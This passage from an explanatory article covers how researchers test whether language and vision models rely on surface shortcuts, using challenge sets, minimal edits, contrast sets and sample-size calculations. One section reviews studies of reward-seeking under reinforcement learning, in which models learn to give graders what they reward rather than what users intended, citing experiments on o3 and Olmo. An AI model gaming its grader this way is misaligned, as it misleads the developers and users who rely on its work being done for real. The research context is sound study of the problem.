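| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Maths, not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

The third row shows that the models already deferred heavily to the user's opinion before the researchers trained them to. Averaging removed most of the damage, but 0.609 is not much better than guessing, because removing a shortcut doesn't teach a model to check mathematics. The method also requires a known shortcut and an editor that changes only that shortcut. It is easy to change a pronoun or an opinion, but much harder to change word overlap without changing the meaning.

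### Variety in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also spread a trait that accompanies success without causing it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ran a small simulation in which actions were rewarded only for their quality but had a second trait correlated with it. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It could not spread if none of the available actions had it. The changes closely followed the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success.

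More varied training might prevent this, since a habit that works in one setting will often fail in another. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training also favours strategies that work across many environments. One of these is seeking reward, or working out what the grader will reward and providing it. If training is divided equally among 50 environments, a strategy that works in all of them gets 50 times as much practice as a trick that works in only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

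Variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over doing what the user asked, because both strategies work in every environment. They differ only where the grader rewards something other than the intended task, and there reward-seeking gets more reward. Training on conflicting items therefore favours reward-seeking here, whereas in the earlier cases it favoured the intended rule, so adding more environments with the same grading flaw would not help.

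Direct evidence is limited. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both results may be right, because the two models were trained very differently. Testing the prediction would require varying the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed, which neither experiment did.

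## What each test design can show

The cases so far relied on six test designs to find out which rule a model uses. Each design can produce a false alarm, a result that looks like a shortcut but has another cause.

| Design | Where it appeared | What it needs | Result that points to a shortcut | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult subset | Agreement across attractors | A large test and a way to sort its items | Far more errors on conflicting items than on similar agreeing ones | The subset is harder for other reasons |
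| Template-built challenge set | Question formation, HANS, sentence templates | A named shortcut and sentences on which it fails | High scores on agreeing items, scores below chance on conflicting ones | The sentences are odd or ambiguous |
| Partial-input baseline | Hypotheses, answer options or exam questions alone | A model that receives only part of each item | A score well above guessing | The clues exist, but the full model doesn't rely on them |
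| Minimal edit | Longer options, swapped X-rays, reward models | An editor and someone to check the edits | The answer follows the edited pattern | The edit also changed the meaning |
| Distractor | Small kiwis, text before a question | Material that is truly irrelevant | Wrong answers that make use of the added material | The material was relevant after all |
| Resampled template | School maths problems | Questions with slots for names and numbers | Lower scores on the copies than on the originals | Harder numbers, or chance |

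### Clues in the data and reliance on them

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains clues, but not that a model trained on the full items relies on them.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model ignores the premise. They chose items that simple models had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows from one set in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving its old answer. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, got 76–90% of the edited SNLI items right for five of the six kinds of change. It got only 42% right when the answer changed from neutral to entailment, though with 50 items the margin of error is about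 14 points. So the model did use the premise, but these scores are below its 91% on the ordinary test, so it may also have relied partly on surface patterns.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated a similar check. It replaced the premise with one from another item chosen at random, which should make the answer neutral, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Across ten datasets covering four kinds of task, reliance on partial inputs depended mainly on the dataset. Giving GPT-3 more worked examples raised its accuracy but made it less likely to change its answer after the replacement.

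A low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of surface patterns, because some patterns, such as word overlap, are visible only when both parts of the input are present. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a hypothesis-only model a few trivial patterns from the premise. The model then solved 15% of the SNLI items that earlier work had classed as "hard".

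Minimal edits have a different weakness, because an edit meant to preserve a text's meaning can change it. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) used a language model to make edits that were supposed to preserve meaning. One of their examples turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A model that calls the edited review negative has arguably read it correctly. They screened edits with an entailment model and rejected those that made the wording much less natural, since awkward wording alone may cause errors. But the "terrible" edit scored 0.65 out of 1 on the entailment check, not far below the 0.74 for a harmless change from "superb" to "good". People still need to review a sample of edits screened this way.

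### A standard of evidence

A convincing case for a shortcut has five parts:

1. The researchers name the pattern and the answer it leads to. Nobody has found such a rule for the answers that changed after random nonsense.
2. The errors go in the direction that the shortcut predicts. When there are only two possible answers, every error on a conflicting item does so, and the telling result is a score well below 50%.
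3. The model does well on matched agreeing items, which have the same length, vocabulary and construction. This rules out general difficulty.
4. People can do the conflicting items.
5. An edit that changes only the pattern changes the model's answer. Without this step, the pattern may just accompany whatever is really misleading the model.

HANS met the first four conditions in 2019, and the edits in *UNMASK* later supplied the fifth for word overlap.

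Suppose a model sorts help-desk emails into urgent and not urgent, and gets 94% of 4,000 test emails right. Someone suspects that it treats the word "immediately" as a sign of urgency. In 200 of the test emails, the word appears but nothing is urgent, as in "The refund arrived immediately, thank you".

| Emails | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 not urgent, with "immediately" | 35% |
| 200 urgent, with "immediately" | 97% |
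| 200 not urgent, similar but without the word | 96% |
| The first 200, with "immediately" changed to "the same day" | 88% |

The model called 130 of the first 200 emails urgent, as the suspected rule predicts. It did well on similar emails without the word, so it doesn't call too many emails urgent in general. If people get 97% of the first 200 right, the emails aren't ambiguous either. The edit raises accuracy by 53 points, so the word causes most of the errors. If the edit had left accuracy near 35%, something else about these emails would be causing the errors, perhaps that many of them mention refunds.

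The 88% also shows that the model can usually recognise these emails as not urgent when the cue is absent.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed making minimal edits a routine part of building a test. Experts, ideally the dataset's creators, make small edits to a test item that change the right answer but keep most of the surface patterns. For example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency", so "with" now attaches to "demanded" instead of "talks". An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right.

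They did this for ten datasets, and estimate that a thousand new items take about a person-week for many of them. These are four of the results, for models that were strong at the time:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Questions about numbers and events in a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
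| Attaching phrases such as "with great urgency" | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Consistency is always the lowest figure because it requires several right answers at once. For film reviews, it is about what independent errors would produce (0.938 × 0.842 = 79%), so it adds little. For the attachment task, independent errors would give 30%, well above the actual 17.3%. The percentages imply that the parser got exactly one sentence right in 114 of the 150 pairs. A parser that ignored the edited words and always attached "with" to the same word would get exactly one right in every pair.

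The DROP result is also consistent with the model using a shortcut. In this dataset, questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. The model scored 47.3 on edits that changed that order and 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step. One would expect the extra step to be harder, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower score.

Some of the researchers took the test on four of the datasets, answering only items they had not written. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after. But on one reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop may come from harder questions. They reported no human scores for DROP or the attachment task, where the model's scores fell further.

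Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model uses a wrong rule but can't confirm that it uses the right one, since nobody can write every relevant edit. The same is true of the other designs.

### Testing on a second dataset

Testing a model on a dataset from another source can reveal a shortcut that nobody guessed in advance, because the new dataset may lack the first one's surface patterns. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026), a multilingual transformer trained to detect fake news in Urdu correctly classified 93% of held-out articles from the same collection. In that collection, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In a second collection, both kinds averaged about 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 99.7% of the second collection's articles fake and was right 50.1% of the time. Training on the second collection and testing on the first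 gave 77% accuracy.

Length is a plausible cause because a typical article in the second collection would count as long in the first. Real and fake articles in the second collection have similar lengths, so length can't help tell them apart. But the collections also differ in other ways, including topic. Politics dominates the first, while cricket and film are prominent in the second.

Haroon also cut articles to 50 words, but only within the first collection, where the score fell slightly, from 0.929 to 0.922. This suggests that the model didn't need the full difference in length to do well on that collection. The test doesn't show whether length caused the failure outside it, and many shortened fake articles would still be longer than the real ones. A better test would cut the second collection's articles to about 35 words and check whether the model starts classifying them as real.

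Some of the paper's results need to be read carefully. It reports a "macro F1" of 0.005 for the failed transfer. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. A model that calls nearly everything fake on a balanced test would get a macro F1 of about 0.34, so 0.005 must be the F1 for real articles alone. The paper also reports that a sarcasm model failed when moved from tweets to forum posts, but says elsewhere that a technical error prevented this run.

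Its English results include an extreme case of a misleading average. In one collection, all the real news came from Reuters, and the transformer and even simple word-based classifiers scored 100%. On a second collection, the transformer scored only 50.1%. A model could get the perfect score on the first collection by recognising Reuters's style alone, though the study didn't isolate that cue.

### Asking for the rule

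In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule behind their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the 480 test grids right, and people got 73%.

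The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. Some captured the intended idea, some fitted the examples in an unintended way, and others were wrong. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to list the values that appeared least often and choose the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. This rule depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for colours in the text version of the puzzle.

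About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and had no number codes to exploit. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules for correct grids.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. The grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which makes the rules useful evidence but doesn't prove that they produced the answers. When each model did 48 puzzles three times, its stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54–56% of eligible cases. The method is therefore better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solves a particular puzzle.

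### How many conflicting items?

Suppose a model's true accuracy on conflicting two-option items is 60%, and a researcher wants to show that it isn't guessing. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a two-sided one-sample test at the 5% level, the required number of items is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

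With 50 items, the power would be below 30%. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 780 items, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Comparing two separate groups, one at 60% and one at 50%, takes nearly 390 items in each.

These figures assume independent items. Copies of one template provide less information, which a mixed-effects analysis takes into account. Measures of change per item also need a noise floor. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were widespread in natural language processing research. It warns that significant improvements in small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect or reverse its direction.

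### Objections to these tests

A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. For example, image networks confidently gave some meaningless patterns labels such as "crossword puzzle". But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people limited to the same list agreed with them more often than chance. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites similar work in which extra task demands hid what language models could do.

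In the ConceptARC study, accuracy understated how often o3 worked out the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

Models can still fail under fair conditions. Firestone describes nine image networks that could learn to tell whether one shape encloses another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. None of the constraints he considers seems to explain this. In tests for shortcuts, researchers can address much of the objection that the test is unfair by including matched items on which the surface pattern gives the right answer, because these items place the same demands on the model. If the model succeeds on those items and fails only where the pattern gives the wrong answer, the test format is unlikely to be the cause.

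Researchers also keep citing failures after models have improved. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) follows a 2017 test that added misleading text to reading-comprehension passages. On the harder version, the best model in the original study scored 39. BERT scored 64 a year later, and XLNet scored 69 in 2019. Yet later papers, including Linzen's 2020 article on the weakness of random splits, cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten analyses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference and found none that covered a model released after summer 2019.

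An old result can show that an average score hid a shortcut in the model tested, but it can't show that today's models use the same shortcut. GPT-4, for example, did much better on HANS than BERT did. Finding out whether newer models use the shortcut requires running the test again on them.

A test made only of one model's mistakes is unfair to that model. If the model gets 95% of 1,000 items right and the researchers keep only the other 50, it scores zero. Bowman notes that similar models will also do badly, and that one could build the same kind of test from a careful person's answers marked wrong, since that person will sometimes disagree with the majority. Such a score therefore doesn't measure ability. Gardner and colleagues avoid the problem by editing test items without consulting a model's answers. Templates that target a specific pattern also avoid it, as long as nobody discards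 the items the model gets right.

A published challenge set can end up in training data, and a model may then learn its templates, as BERT partly did with HANS. A high score on an old public test is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut, but a low score is still informative.

One response is to generate new items. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of about three. A rule that works by luck on one grid is less likely to work on all ten. The best of the open-weight models tested got 63% of single grids right, but none got all ten right on more than 24% of puzzles. Requiring all ten also penalises occasional slips. But a model with an independent 63% chance on every grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time,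 so the models evidently solve some puzzles reliably.

Another response is to test models on private material. Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026), in *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, had four models write tests for computer programs, then measured the share of planted faults that the tests caught. Working from the source code alone, all four scored 100% on a public database program. The best scored 10% on a component of SAP's private database, and 25% with extra files for context.

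The contrast is suggestive, but the private component has over three times as many lines of code, and each experiment ran only twice. The 100% score is also hard to interpret, because the models' tests ran only 63–83% of the public program's lines, and a test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs. Either all the planted faults were in lines the tests ran, or the score excluded some of them.

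### What to print beside the average

A report on a model's accuracy should also give:

- the suspected shortcut, the share of test items that conflict with it, and how the researchers identified them;
- accuracy on agreeing and conflicting items separately, with the number of items and an interval for each;
- the share of wrong answers that match the shortcut's answer, when there are more than two options;
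- human accuracy on the same items;
- the result of each training run, or of repeated attempts by a finished model;
- the model's version and how it compares with the best current models, as Bowman recommends;
- whether anyone built the test to defeat that model or a similar one, and when the items became public.

For the help-desk model, the main line would give 94% accuracy on all 4,000 emails, 35% on the 200 non-urgent emails containing "immediately" (95% interval 29–42%), and 97% on the other 3,800.
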